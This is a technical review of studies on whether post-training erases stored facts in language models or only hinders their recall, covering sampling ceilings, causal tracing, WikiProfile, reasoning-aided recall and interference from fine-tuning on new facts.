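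For answers that are names, the system keeps every name that appears in a large enough share of the samples. It gives a city of death only if at least 40% of 128 samples agree on it. If nothing passes the threshold, it returns an empty answer. This is correct and earns full marks if the person is alive or the company is unlisted.

The base version of Gemma 3 27B scored 0.684 on the official test with this system. The tuned version, with a different system built around its chat format, scored 0.568. (The score is an average F1 over about 475 questions.) The base model was ahead on all six relations, but by very different amounts:

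| Relation | Tuned, chat system | Base, completion system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.617 | 0.820 | 0.203 |
| Venue capacity | 0.160 | 0.316 | 0.156 |
| City of death | 0.480 | 0.570 | 0.090 |
| Stock exchange | 0.784 | 0.872 | 0.088 |
| Award winners | 0.271 | 0.338 | 0.067 |
| Land borders | 0.946 | 0.958 | 0.012 |

That comparison changes the weights, the prompt and the rest of the system together, so Khalil and Mourad also ran the completion system on both versions of all four models. Changing only the weights lowered the score by 0.085 for each of the two Gemma 3 models, 0.016 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.000 for Gemma 2 27B. The weights therefore account for about three quarters of the 0.116 gap in Gemma 3 27B. The 8-point gap that the probe found in Gemma 2 27B did not appear in the overall score, but that gap was for areas alone, and the overall score averages all six relations.

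### Was the chat system good enough?

Khalil and Mourad made the chat system considerably more elaborate than the completion system, to answer the possible objection that they had tuned their method for the base version and given the chat version a weak substitute. The chat prompt defined the relation and included six solved examples. Each sample used a different hint about how to approach the question, such as going round a country's borders clockwise, because the hints produced more useful variety than random sampling. The model then judged each candidate answer separately with a yes or a no. A small statistical model, fitted on the training data, combined those judgements with how often each answer appeared, and the system chose the set of answers with the highest expected score.

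This version scored 0.568. Since the tuned weights lost 0.085 in the completion system, the tuned Gemma 3 27B must have scored about 0.60 there, higher than in the chat system designed for it. The completion prompt evidently didn't handicap the tuned model compared with this chat system.

A better chat system might still be possible, since this one confined the model's output to a fixed data format, which probably left little room for reasoning before an answer. Bui, Do and Nguyen (2026, *REAP*) entered the same contest with an instruct model, Mistral-Small-24B, and had it reason step by step. For an area, the model first worked out which place the name referred to, then recalled the figure and converted the units. Their system scored 0.77 on areas and 0.62 overall. On the validation data, its area score fell from 0.82 to 0.55 when they asked for the answer directly.

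This result comes from a different model, so it doesn't show what Gemma 3 could do, but it does show that an instruct model can hold many more areas than it gives when asked directly. In Khalil and Mourad's probe, however, the reasoning-tuned and ordinary tuned versions of Qwen3-30B both scored 43% in the chat format. Written reasoning might close part of the gap in Gemma 3, and it would be easy to test this on the same 100 areas.

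### Does a lower ceiling mean forgotten facts?

Khalil and Mourad concluded from the falling ceiling that the tuned Gemma 3 27B had forgotten facts. In Gemma 2 and Mistral-Nemo, where the ceiling barely moved, they thought the right answers were still turning up and losing the vote. The distinction is useful, but 8 to 12 samples are too few to support the claim about forgetting. If a model gives the right answer with probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ samples is

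$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With ten samples, an answer with a 20% probability appears at least once 89% of the time, and one with a 5% probability only 40% of the time. Post-training could therefore lower the ceiling a lot just by making right answers rarer. Khalil and Mourad at one point describe the facts as "extremely rare" in the tuned model's output, which is a weaker claim than saying the model forgot them and fits the evidence better.

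Post-training could make right answers rarer simply by making a model's output less varied. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 answers to each prompt from versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Averaged over 15 tasks, the chat model kept 34% of the base model's variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) also found a substantial drop in variety between the official base and instruct versions of models from several families on story writing.

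Chat templates narrow the output further. Yun and colleagues found that five tuned models mostly gave more varied answers to a plain instruction than to the same instruction inside a template. They also found that raising the sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) added less variety when the template was present. In the probe, it is unclear which prompt produced the lower ceilings. Khalil and Mourad discuss them as results of the completion prompt but label them in their table as results of the chat prompt. If the label is right, the template could explain some of the drop in the ceilings.

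Narrower sampling has more trouble explaining the voted scores. Suppose post-training only sharpens the model's preferences, raising each answer's probability to a power $\beta > 1$ and rescaling:

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}.$$

The voted score of Gemma 3 27B fell by 30 points, so the model's most probable answer must have changed for many places. If the only change had been that rare answers became rarer, the ceiling would have fallen, but the most probable answer would have stayed the same, and a vote on exact answers should have been at least as reliable.

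This argument is weaker when the vote groups similar numbers, because a base model's scattered near-misses then count toward the correct answer. Suppose a base model gives 530, 535 and 540 a probability of 10% each and 900 a probability of 20%, with the rest scattered thinly. The correct group wins by 30% to 20%. Setting $\beta = 2$ squares each probability, which gives the group a weight of 0.03 and 900 a weight of 0.04, so the wrong answer wins even though the ranking of individual numbers hasn't changed.

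Voting can favour models with more varied answers in other ways too. Karouzos and colleagues compared two versions of Olmo 3 that were both right about 49% of the time on algebra problems. The version whose correct answers were twice as varied gained 15 points from a vote over 16 samples, and the other gained 7. On GSM8K, voting added 24 points for the base model and 0.4 for the Think model, but the Think model was already at 93% and had little room to improve. Comparing votes will therefore tend to show a larger gap than comparing single answers. The base Gemma 3 27B gained about 0.04 when Khalil and Mourad increased the samples from 8 to 64, and part of that gain came from a change of prompt. The whole gain is less than half of the 0.085 loss, though it leaves out whatever the first eight samples contributed.

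The 30-point loss in the probe probably also overstates how much Gemma 3 lost on facts in general, because it was measured on areas, which had the largest gap of the six relations in the full systems. For venue capacities, Khalil and Mourad report only that no tuned version beat its base in the probe. Areas and capacities together account for about two thirds of the overall difference between the chat and completion systems. Exact figures may be unusually easy to disturb, since a slight shift in the probabilities of a few digits can push an answer outside the 5% limit.

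Finally, there are only four pairs, and two of them are different sizes of the same model. The link between a collapsing ceiling and a large loss therefore rests on effectively three tuning recipes. The results from Khan and colleagues make it more credible that recipes differ this much, since the losses they measured ranged from nothing in Mixtral to 24 points in Gemma 7B.

### What would separate the explanations?

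The simplest test is to draw far more samples from both versions with the same prompt and plot how the share of questions answered correctly at least once rises with the number of samples. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) plotted these curves with up to 256 samples for three instruct models, before and after reinforcement learning on factual questions. After the training, one or two samples yielded as many right answers as 16 or 32 had before. By 256 samples the curves had nearly met, so the training had mostly made the models more likely to give right answers they could already produce. If the tuned Gemma 3 caught up with its base in the same way, correct facts would have become rarer in its answers but would not have disappeared.

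A curve that stayed lower would be harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues also looked at questions for which 128 samples had produced no right answer. After reinforcement learning on other questions, the models answered 6% to 13% of these correctly on the first try. Some of those answers may be better guesses, but the result makes it unsafe to treat an answer as lost because it is missing from 128 samples, let alone 12. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of hidden knowledge in language models, reports cases where a model's internal scores identify the right answer perfectly but repeated sampling is still unlikely to produce it even once.

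Areas would also be a poor choice for this test, because a model can get them right by guessing repeatedly. A model guessing at random, evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10 and 10,000 square kilometres, would land within 5% of the truth about 1.4% of the time. The chance that at least one guess is that close rises to about 14% with ten samples and 98% with 256. A model with more varied output is more likely to be right by chance, so the test should use names, or subtract the rate at which each model's samples match the area of some other place.

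Ranking the answers by probability avoids sampling. In the 100-option test from Khan and colleagues, if tuning had only made a model more confident in the answers it already favoured, the right object would mostly stay ahead of the 99 wrong ones. If the model had lost the fact or could no longer retrieve it, the right object would fall in the ranking. In the first-generation Gemma 7B, the right object ranked first for 75% of facts in the base version and 51% in the tuned one. Narrower sampling can't explain that drop, but a weaker ability to learn from a bare list could. Running the same ranking on Gemma 3, once after a list and once inside its chat template, would test both explanations on the model with the largest known loss in the probe.

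## Are the facts erased, or stored but harder to retrieve?

A chat model can fail to give a fact that its base version knew. Post-training may have overwritten the weights that stored the fact, or the weights may still store it but an ordinary question no longer retrieves it. Khalil and Mourad traced the loss in Gemma 3 to the weights rather than the prompt, but this fits both explanations, because the weights contain both the facts and whatever the network uses to look them up. The fall in the sampling ceiling also fits both, since a stored fact can be too improbable to appear in a dozen samples.

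The best evidence that a model still stores a fact is that researchers can recover it without supplying it. They might reword the question, add surrounding text, let the model reason first, edit the network's internal state, or train it briefly on unrelated text. If the model then answers correctly more often than it would by guessing, the information was still there. Erasure is harder to establish because, even if these attempts fail, another might succeed. Stronger evidence of erasure would be that the model needs as much training to relearn the fact as to learn a new one.

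Claims that forgetting is "lost access" can rest on indirect evidence. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) interprets forgetting this way because the model kept its probability for one statement of each fact, but the researchers acknowledge that they never showed the forgotten answers to be recoverable.

### A fact that one wording finds and another misses

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) deliberately created a retrieval failure in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. They taught two copies of a small model, Pythia-410M, the capitals of 1,000 invented countries. One copy saw only statements such as "The capital of A is B", while the other saw the same facts in five forms, including a question and a dialogue. Both copies then learned the capitals of 1,000 new countries through identical training on plain statements.

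Both copies correctly completed "The capital of X is" for more than 99% of the new countries they were tested on. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen in training, the statement-only copy got 0.0% right and the five-form copy got 97.7%. The statement-only copy still scored zero after four times as much training on the new facts. Someone who tested it only with the second prompt would have concluded that it had learned nothing.

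Jang and colleagues also restored recall by changing the network's internal computation. At every layer, a network represents each token as a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that later layers use. When they replaced the hidden state just before the answer with the one from the working prompt, accuracy on the failing prompt rose from 0% to 96.3%. The replacement might have carried the answer with it, so they also tried adding one fixed direction to the hidden state, the same for every country. That raised accuracy to 92.1%, and a direction derived from birth years instead of capitals did almost as well. Neither direction could contain the individual capitals, which must therefore have been in the weights.

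The experiment used invented facts that a tiny model learned from one sentence pattern, whereas pretraining usually presents a fact in many ways. A failure tied to one wording also can't fully explain the results for Gemma 3 27B, where the tuned model did equally badly with the chat prompt and the completion prompt. But the experiment does show that a low score, even zero, doesn't prove a fact was erased.

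### Tracing where a fact affects the answer

*Causal tracing* is a way to find which hidden states carry the information behind an answer. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used it to compare base models with their post-trained versions. It needs a pair of sentences that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France", which is true, and "The city of Seattle is in France", which is false. Each sentence follows four solved examples and ends with "This statement is:", and the model answers TRUE or FALSE. The procedure has three steps:

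1. Run the true sentence through the model and save the hidden state of every token at every layer.
2. Run the false sentence and save its hidden states too.
3. Run the false sentence again, but replace one hidden state, say the one for "Seattle" at layer 10, with the saved state from the same position in the true sentence. Let the later layers continue from there.

If the answer moves from FALSE towards TRUE, the replaced state carried information that matters to the judgement. The score for token $i$ at layer $l$ is

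$$M_i^l = \log \frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})},$$

measured after the replacement. Repeating the third step for every token and layer produces a map of where the information sits, and Du and colleagues averaged these maps over many pairs of sentences.

The maps for Llama 3.1 8B and its instruct version were nearly the same. Both showed strong effects at the subject, the object and the last token, and their correlation ranged from 0.98 to 0.998 across all seven sets of statements. A version with instruction tuning alone gave almost the same range. One of the seven sets came from the instruction data, so the similarity also holds for facts included in the tuning.

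Du and colleagues then moved hidden states between models. When they put a state from the base model's run on the true sentence into the tuned model's run on the false one, the answer almost always shifted as it should. Moving states from the tuned model into the base model often failed to shift the answer. They concluded that the base model's representations still work after post-training, but post-training also develops new ones that the base model can't use.

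They also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads hidden states, to tell true statements from false ones. A probe trained on the base Llama's states classified the instruct model's states about as accurately as one trained on the instruct model itself, with differences of less than 4 points on six sets of statements. So the internal signal that separates true from false seems to survive post-training too.

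These results make it unlikely that instruction tuning erases or moves simple facts on a large scale, but they are weak evidence about the facts that chat models lose. The statements were easy, and some, such as "Seventy-eight is larger than seventy-three", hardly test stored facts. Judging a statement true or false is also closer to a multiple-choice exam than to free recall, and chat models' multiple-choice scores often stay about the same while their recall falls.

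The way the researchers processed the maps also helped make the correlations high. They divided the range of scores into 20 equal bins, set everything in the lower ten to zero, and gave the upper ten values from 0.1 to 1. This removed differences among the weaker effects, and two maps that are mostly zeros will correlate strongly if they share a few high values. Even so, individual locations differed by as much as 0.5 on that scale.

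Causal tracing works only when the model can do the task. An instruction-tuned Mistral 7B did badly on negated Spanish translations, giving TRUE a probability of about 78% when the statement was false. Its causal tracing map had a correlation of −0.08 with the base model's, because almost any replacement left the answer at TRUE. Du and colleagues reasonably set this case aside, but the same problem would arise with a fact the tuned model can't recall. For such facts, transferring hidden states from the base model to the tuned model would be more informative. If the tuned model gave the right answer once it received the base model's hidden state for the subject, its later layers could still use the fact, and the problem would lie earlier in the network.

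### Undoing part of the training

Another approach is to partly reverse post-training and see whether the facts come back. In *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 models for ten epochs (passes through the data) on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with answers. They then trained versions saved at different points in that process for one more epoch on ordinary web text, with as many tokens as one epoch of Alpaca. They chose passages that Llama already predicted very well, so that this step would restore the model's familiarity with plain text without teaching it much.

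The web text restored that familiarity. However long the instruction tuning had lasted, the restored models predicted unseen web text about as well as the base model did. Their scores on MMLU and ARC, another multiple-choice test, depended on the amount of instruction tuning. Early on, most tuned models scored below the base model, and the restored ones matched or beat it. After about four epochs of tuning for the 7-billion-parameter model, or two for the 13-billion-parameter one, restoring still improved scores but no longer brought them up to the base model's level. Zhang and colleagues call the first stage *pseudo forgetting* and the second *actual forgetting*.

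The early recovery is good evidence that the knowledge was still stored, because general web text is unlikely to have retaught the contents of an exam. The late result does not justify the name "actual forgetting". A single epoch of web text may have been too little to undo ten epochs of tuning, and a different kind of restoration might have worked better. The effects were also only a few points, and the plots include no base model that received the same extra web text. The turning point doesn't carry over to current chat models either. Four epochs of Alpaca amount to about 200,000 examples, a tenth of the number of prompts in Olmo 3's instruction data, but each example is repeated four times, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that memorising them causes part of the damage.

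Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found the same order of events where they could measure it more precisely. They trained small networks on strings from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on strings that used only some of its rules. The networks soon stopped producing the dropped rules, but for orders of magnitude more steps they could still interpret those rules in their input. The time until each change depended differently on the learning rate $\eta$, the size of each training step:

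$$t_{\text{output}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{representation}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}.$$

Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time until the output changes and quadruples the time until the internal representation decays. This result is for a grammar rule rather than a fact about the world, but Luo and colleagues saw a similar separation in a bilingual model they fine-tuned on one of its languages.

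The most direct test on real facts edits the weights. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) took facts that the base model OLMo 2 1B answered correctly, then fine-tuned the model on unrelated documents about either invented people or real products. Recall of the old facts collapsed. When the documents were about invented people, recall later recovered and then slowly declined, although the old facts never appeared in the fine-tuning data. When they were about products, recall never recovered.

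They explain the collapse with a stripped-down memory in which each fact pairs a key (its subject) with a value (its answer). The keys partly resemble one another, so training on new facts also moves the hidden state $h_{\text{old}}$ of every old fact, approximately by

$$\frac{dh_{\text{old}}}{dt} = -\alpha \, \bar{\delta}_{\text{new}},$$

where $\alpha$ measures how much the keys have in common and $\bar{\delta}_{\text{new}}$ is the average error signal from the new facts. The shift is the same for every old fact, so it leaves the differences between them intact but pushes them all towards the new answers. Even at the bottom of the collapse in this small model, most old facts still ranked their own answer first among the old type of answers, and it lost only to answers of the new type.

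If that is also what happens in a real model, much of the damage should lie along one direction in each weight matrix. The change that fine-tuning makes to a matrix can be split into simple components of decreasing size,

$$W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots,$$

and Palit and colleagues subtracted only the largest, $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$, from every matrix in the model's main layers. Most of the old facts came back, including those that continued training on products had never restored. Removing a random component of the same size changed nothing. Since the edit contains no list of old facts, most of the missing ones must still have been in the weights. A slower loss remained after the edit, and that part looks more like real erosion of individual facts.

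This result comes from one small model trained on documents that state new facts, not on instructions or preferences. The same subtraction is possible for any chat model whose base version is public, including Gemma 3. But post-training has several stages, so the largest component of the change it makes may hold the chat behaviour itself rather than anything that hides facts. If removing that component restored recall with a completion prompt, erasure would be an unlikely explanation, but a failure to restore recall wouldn't settle the question.

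### Separating storage from recall in large chat models

Outsiders cannot edit a model's weights when a company keeps them private, so *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses only prompts to test whether a model has stored a fact. Its benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions for each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For example, one fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another group.

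To test whether a model has *encoded* (stored) this fact, they give it the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and ask it to continue. A second version ends with a question instead of the unfinished sentence, because chat models are less used to continuing documents. To test whether the model *knows* the fact, they ask four questions without the article. Two ask for the bassist, and two reverse the question and ask for the band.

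A model answers each question eight times, and another model grades the answers. The grade for question $q$ is the share of scorable answers that are correct,

$$g(q) = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{incorrect}}.$$

A fact counts as encoded if $g(q) > 0.5$ on at least one of the two tasks that include the article text, and as known if $g(q) > 0.5$ on all four questions asked without that text. Non-answers don't count as incorrect, so refusals can't explain much of the difference between encoded and known facts.

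The table shows results for six of the 13 models, as percentages of all facts. The last three columns divide the encoded facts. "Thinking" means the model writes out reasoning before it answers.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Not known either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
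| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded nearly all the facts, but when answering without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. The problem was worse for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. It could recall 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed pages.

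The size of the recall problem depends heavily on how knowing is defined. Under the full definition, a model that names a band's bassist every time but can't name the band from the bassist counts as not knowing the fact. Judged by the forward questions alone, GPT-5 knew 82.9% of its encoded facts, so it failed on about 17%, half the failure rate under the full definition. The reverse questions still provide some good evidence that the facts are stored. When models had four options to choose from, they found these questions no harder than the forward ones, so they could recognise answers that they couldn't produce.

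The encoding test might overstate how many facts a model has stored, since the model could sometimes guess the missing text from its surroundings. Calderon and colleagues screened out facts that seemed guessable, and the smallest Gemma 3 model scored only 14%, so the surrounding text alone doesn't reveal most answers. A larger model probably guesses better, but guessing is unlikely to account for scores above 95%.

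WikiProfile therefore shows that chat models fail to retrieve many facts they have stored. It doesn't show that post-training caused the failures, because Calderon and colleagues didn't compare any chat model with its own base version. Some of the failures very likely began in pretraining. For example, models that simply learned a fact in one direction also have trouble with reverse questions. Running the benchmark on both versions of Gemma 3 27B would help show what post-training changed. If it only made retrieval harder, the tuned model should encode as many facts as the base model but retrieve fewer of them.

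### What thinking recovers

Writing out reasoning helps models recall facts, even for a question like "Where did Oasis play their first show?", where there is nothing to work out. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues found encoded but not directly known. It recovered less than 20% of the facts that were not encoded, which suggests that the models were mostly retrieving stored answers rather than deducing new ones.

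In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why thinking improves recall, using models in which they could turn thinking on or off without changing the weights. Part of the benefit came from extra computation alone. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler reduced accuracy, and no amount matched real reasoning.

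Most of the benefit of reasoning came from recalling related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the model the rest as a short list with thinking turned off. This restored most of the gain. For the Oasis question, a model might first recall the band's early years in Manchester, which makes the name of the club easier to retrieve. But a model that invents a related fact while reasoning is more likely to give a false answer.

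Thinking also let models produce correct answers that they missed when sampled repeatedly without it. Gekhman and colleagues drew up to 100 answers per question, and the advantage of thinking often grew with the number of samples. For Qwen3-32B, thinking nearly doubled the share of questions with at least one right answer. It may also help explain why the larger Olmo 3 Think model did better on PopQA than the chat model from the same base, though the two were also trained differently.

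These gains seem to depend on training the model to reason. Calderon and colleagues could only prompt Gemma 3 to think step by step, and in the 27-billion-parameter model this recovered about a fifth of the facts it had encoded but didn't directly know. The prompt made the model more likely to give at least one right answer in eight attempts but also less consistent, so it may have varied the answers more than it improved retrieval.

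## Does learning new facts in fine-tuning damage old ones?

Instruction tuning trains a model to imitate reference answers, even when they contain facts it didn't learn in pretraining. John Schulman, one of ChatGPT's developers, suggested in a 2023 lecture that training on such answers teaches a model to make things up. Controlled experiments have since found that learning new facts can also damage recall of old ones. Most of the damage occurs late in training, but its extent depends heavily on how much the new subjects resemble the old ones.

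### Sorting facts by how well the model knows them

To measure this damage, researchers first need to know which facts the base model already has. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) developed a sorting method called SliCK and applied it to PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They took questions like "Where is Paris located?" from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from Wikidata.

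They put each question to the model in ten different prompts, each with four solved examples. For each prompt they recorded the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token, plus 16 random samples. That makes 170 answers per question, which they used to define four categories:

| Category | Definition | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most probable answer is right with all ten prompts | 24% |
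| Maybe known | The most probable answer is right with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | The most probable answer is never right, but a random sample sometimes is | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | 36% |

Some "unknown" facts may be ones the model had stored but did not produce in 170 attempts. There are probably few of these, because the fine-tuned models never answered more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

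### Most of the damage comes late

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with answers, varying the share of unknown facts from none to all. The test questions were about other subjects, so the model could not learn their answers from the training. For each mixture, they compared stopping at the epoch with the best accuracy on separate development data, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, with stopping after 50 epochs, by which time the model had fitted all of its training data.

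By the early stopping point, the model had fitted most of the known facts but only a few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown facts from the training data made almost no difference to test accuracy. After 50 epochs, the unknown facts lowered test accuracy in proportion to their share of the data. When a model was trained only on unknown facts, its test accuracy fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8%, and its accuracy on highly known questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. The accuracy of a model trained only on "maybe known" facts barely changed (43.6% to 43.2%), so long training alone did not cause the drop.

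A simple equation fits the results from all the mixtures fairly well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and each $N$ is the number of examples of that kind the model has fitted so far. If half the data are unknown facts, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. With that mixture, accuracy fell by 4.2 points between the two stopping points, from 43.0% to 38.8%, but this is not an independent check because the equation was fitted to the same runs.

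The harm also extended to seven kinds of question absent from the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could hurt answers about who founded a company. The coefficient for unknown facts was smaller on these questions, at −3.0. Gekhman and colleagues took the harm to these other questions as a sign that the model was learning to give answers its knowledge doesn't support.

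They also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and this accuracy held up after 50 epochs. But it answered only 36% of all the test questions correctly, compared with 43% for the model trained on the real answers, probably because it also declined questions it could have answered.

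Yuan and colleagues ran a simpler version of the experiment on LLaMA-7B and tested it on FACT-BENCH. They counted a fact as known if the model had answered a question about it correctly, and sampled 2,500 known and 2,500 unknown facts for training. The scores below are for prompts without solved examples.

| Fine-tuning data | Exact match | Contains |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.65% | 35.20% |
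| Known facts | 33.00% | 33.85% |
| Known and unknown facts | 29.30% | 30.25% |
| Unknown facts | 27.55% | 28.75% |
| Real questions with shuffled answers | 10.75% | 12.45% |

Exact match rose in the first three tuned models because they had learned to answer briefly. On the contains score, every tuned model did worse than the base model. Training on known facts lowered the score by 1.35 points, which could be chance, while training on unknown facts lowered it by 6.45. These losses are probably a little too large, because the base model's longer answers have more chances to include the right name. The gap of about 5 points between the known-fact and unknown-fact models is more reliable, since both answer briefly. That gap could still exist merely because unknown facts are less useful as training data. Gekhman and colleagues ruled this out for long training by removing the unknown facts and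 finding that accuracy improved.

### Habit, capacity or interference?

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, investigated why the damage happens. They fine-tuned the base model Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tracked its accuracy on other highly known facts held out of training. Accuracy peaked at 93% within the first two epochs, while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts and levelled off once it had learned them. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy on the held-out facts stayed high and ended at 95.8%. Two larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, ended at 85–86% with the mixed data and 95–97% with known facts only.

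Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less securely. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on "maybe known" facts fell from about 64% to 43% with the mixed data, but only to about 60% with known facts alone. Training on highly known facts still cut accuracy on weakly known facts from around 16% to below 5%, while the mixed data left it at about 14%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that this training adapts the model to facts that are easy to retrieve and makes it worse at recalling those that take more effort. If so, tuning can make some facts harder to recall without teaching the model anything new.

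They considered three explanations for the main loss:

- **Habit.** Every training example rewards giving an answer, so the model learns to answer whether or not it knows. Any set of unknown facts should then do similar damage.
- **Capacity.** The network has limited room, and new facts displace old ones. The damage should grow with the number of new facts, whatever they are about.
- **Interference.** Learning a new fact also changes the model's response to similar subjects. The damage should depend on how closely the new subjects resemble the old ones.

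Kaplan and colleagues taught a model which countries invented places are in. They kept the question wording, the real countries and the training settings the same, and changed only the names of the places. Some names recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. Training on a million name-like places lowered accuracy on held-out real places by 39 points, while training on random identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million.

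Names between these two extremes had intermediate effects. Kaplan and colleagues made them by replacing one or two pieces of each realistic name with random pieces, then trained on 10,000 facts for each kind of name. They had already measured how similar the base model's internal representations of these names were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the representations point in the same direction.

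| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is good evidence for interference, because a network short of capacity should lose old facts whatever names the new ones use, and a general habit of answering should form equally well with either kind of name. The test is weaker at ruling out a narrower habit. A model could learn to guess whenever it sees an identifier beginning with "Loc_" and still treat Milan as before, but a habit of guessing about unfamiliar city names might spread to real cities because the names are similar. This would produce much the same results as interference.

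### A small associative memory

Kaplan and colleagues explain interference with a simplified memory like the one Palit and colleagues used, in which each fact pairs a key with an answer. The key $k_x$ is the hidden state for subject $x$, and each answer $y$ has a direction $u_y$. The memory is a matrix that adds up one term for each stored fact,

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)} k_x^\top,$$

where $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$. The score of answer $y$ for subject $x$ is $s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$, and the model gives the answer with the highest score.

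Suppose training now adds a new subject $j$ with answer $a$. One training step of size $\eta$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta \; u_y^\top (u_a - \bar{u}) \; (k_j^\top k_h),$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the average of the answer directions, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them for the new subject. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. If it is zero, the old fact doesn't move.

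In an example with invented numbers, the memory holds one fact, that Milan is in Italy. Italy and Greece are the only possible answers, and their directions are at right angles. For Milan, Italy scores 1 and Greece 0. The new fact is that Bergadena is in Greece, and Bergadena's key has an overlap of 0.8 with Milan's. Before training, Italy therefore scores 0.8 for Bergadena and Greece 0, giving probabilities of 69% and 31%. One large training step with $\eta = 1$ lowers Italy's score for Bergadena by 0.69 and raises Greece's by the same amount, so the model now correctly puts Bergadena in Greece. Because the keys overlap, the same step also shifts Milan's scores by 0.8 × 0.69 = 0.55. Italy drops to 0.45 and Greece rises to 0.55, so the model now wrongly puts Milan in Greece.

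If the new subject is instead an identifier whose key has an overlap of 0.1 with Milan's, the same step teaches the model the new fact but changes Milan's scores by only 0.05. The model still places Milan in Italy, by 0.95 to 0.05.

When a model learns many new facts, the risk to an old fact depends on the total squared overlap between its key $k_h$ and the new facts' keys $k_j$, which is $S_h = \sum_j (k_j^\top k_h)^2$ for keys of length 1. The risk also depends on the old fact's margin, the right answer's lead over the next most likely answer. A smaller margin takes less interference to reverse, which would explain why "maybe known" facts suffered more than highly known ones.

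The model fits less well when the number of facts changes. A million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 give a total of at least 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places can't exceed 10,000 even if every overlap is perfect. The identifiers should therefore do more damage, but the drop was about 4 points with the identifiers and about 10 with the name-like places. The measured similarities may include a large component that all the representations share and that matters little for recall. The model is best used qualitatively, as Kaplan and colleagues present it.

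A model may still store old facts that it can't recall after fine-tuning on new ones, since Palit and colleagues recovered most of the facts that interference had hidden in their experiment.

### Similar wording and borrowed phrases

New and old facts can share more than names. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university subject and a university. They taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B the facts about 2,000 of these people through further pretraining, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers. The fine-tuning used known facts about half of those 2,000 people, and the test used the other half. In each experiment, the researchers replaced one type of known fact in the fine-tuning data with facts about the 1,000 people the model had never seen.

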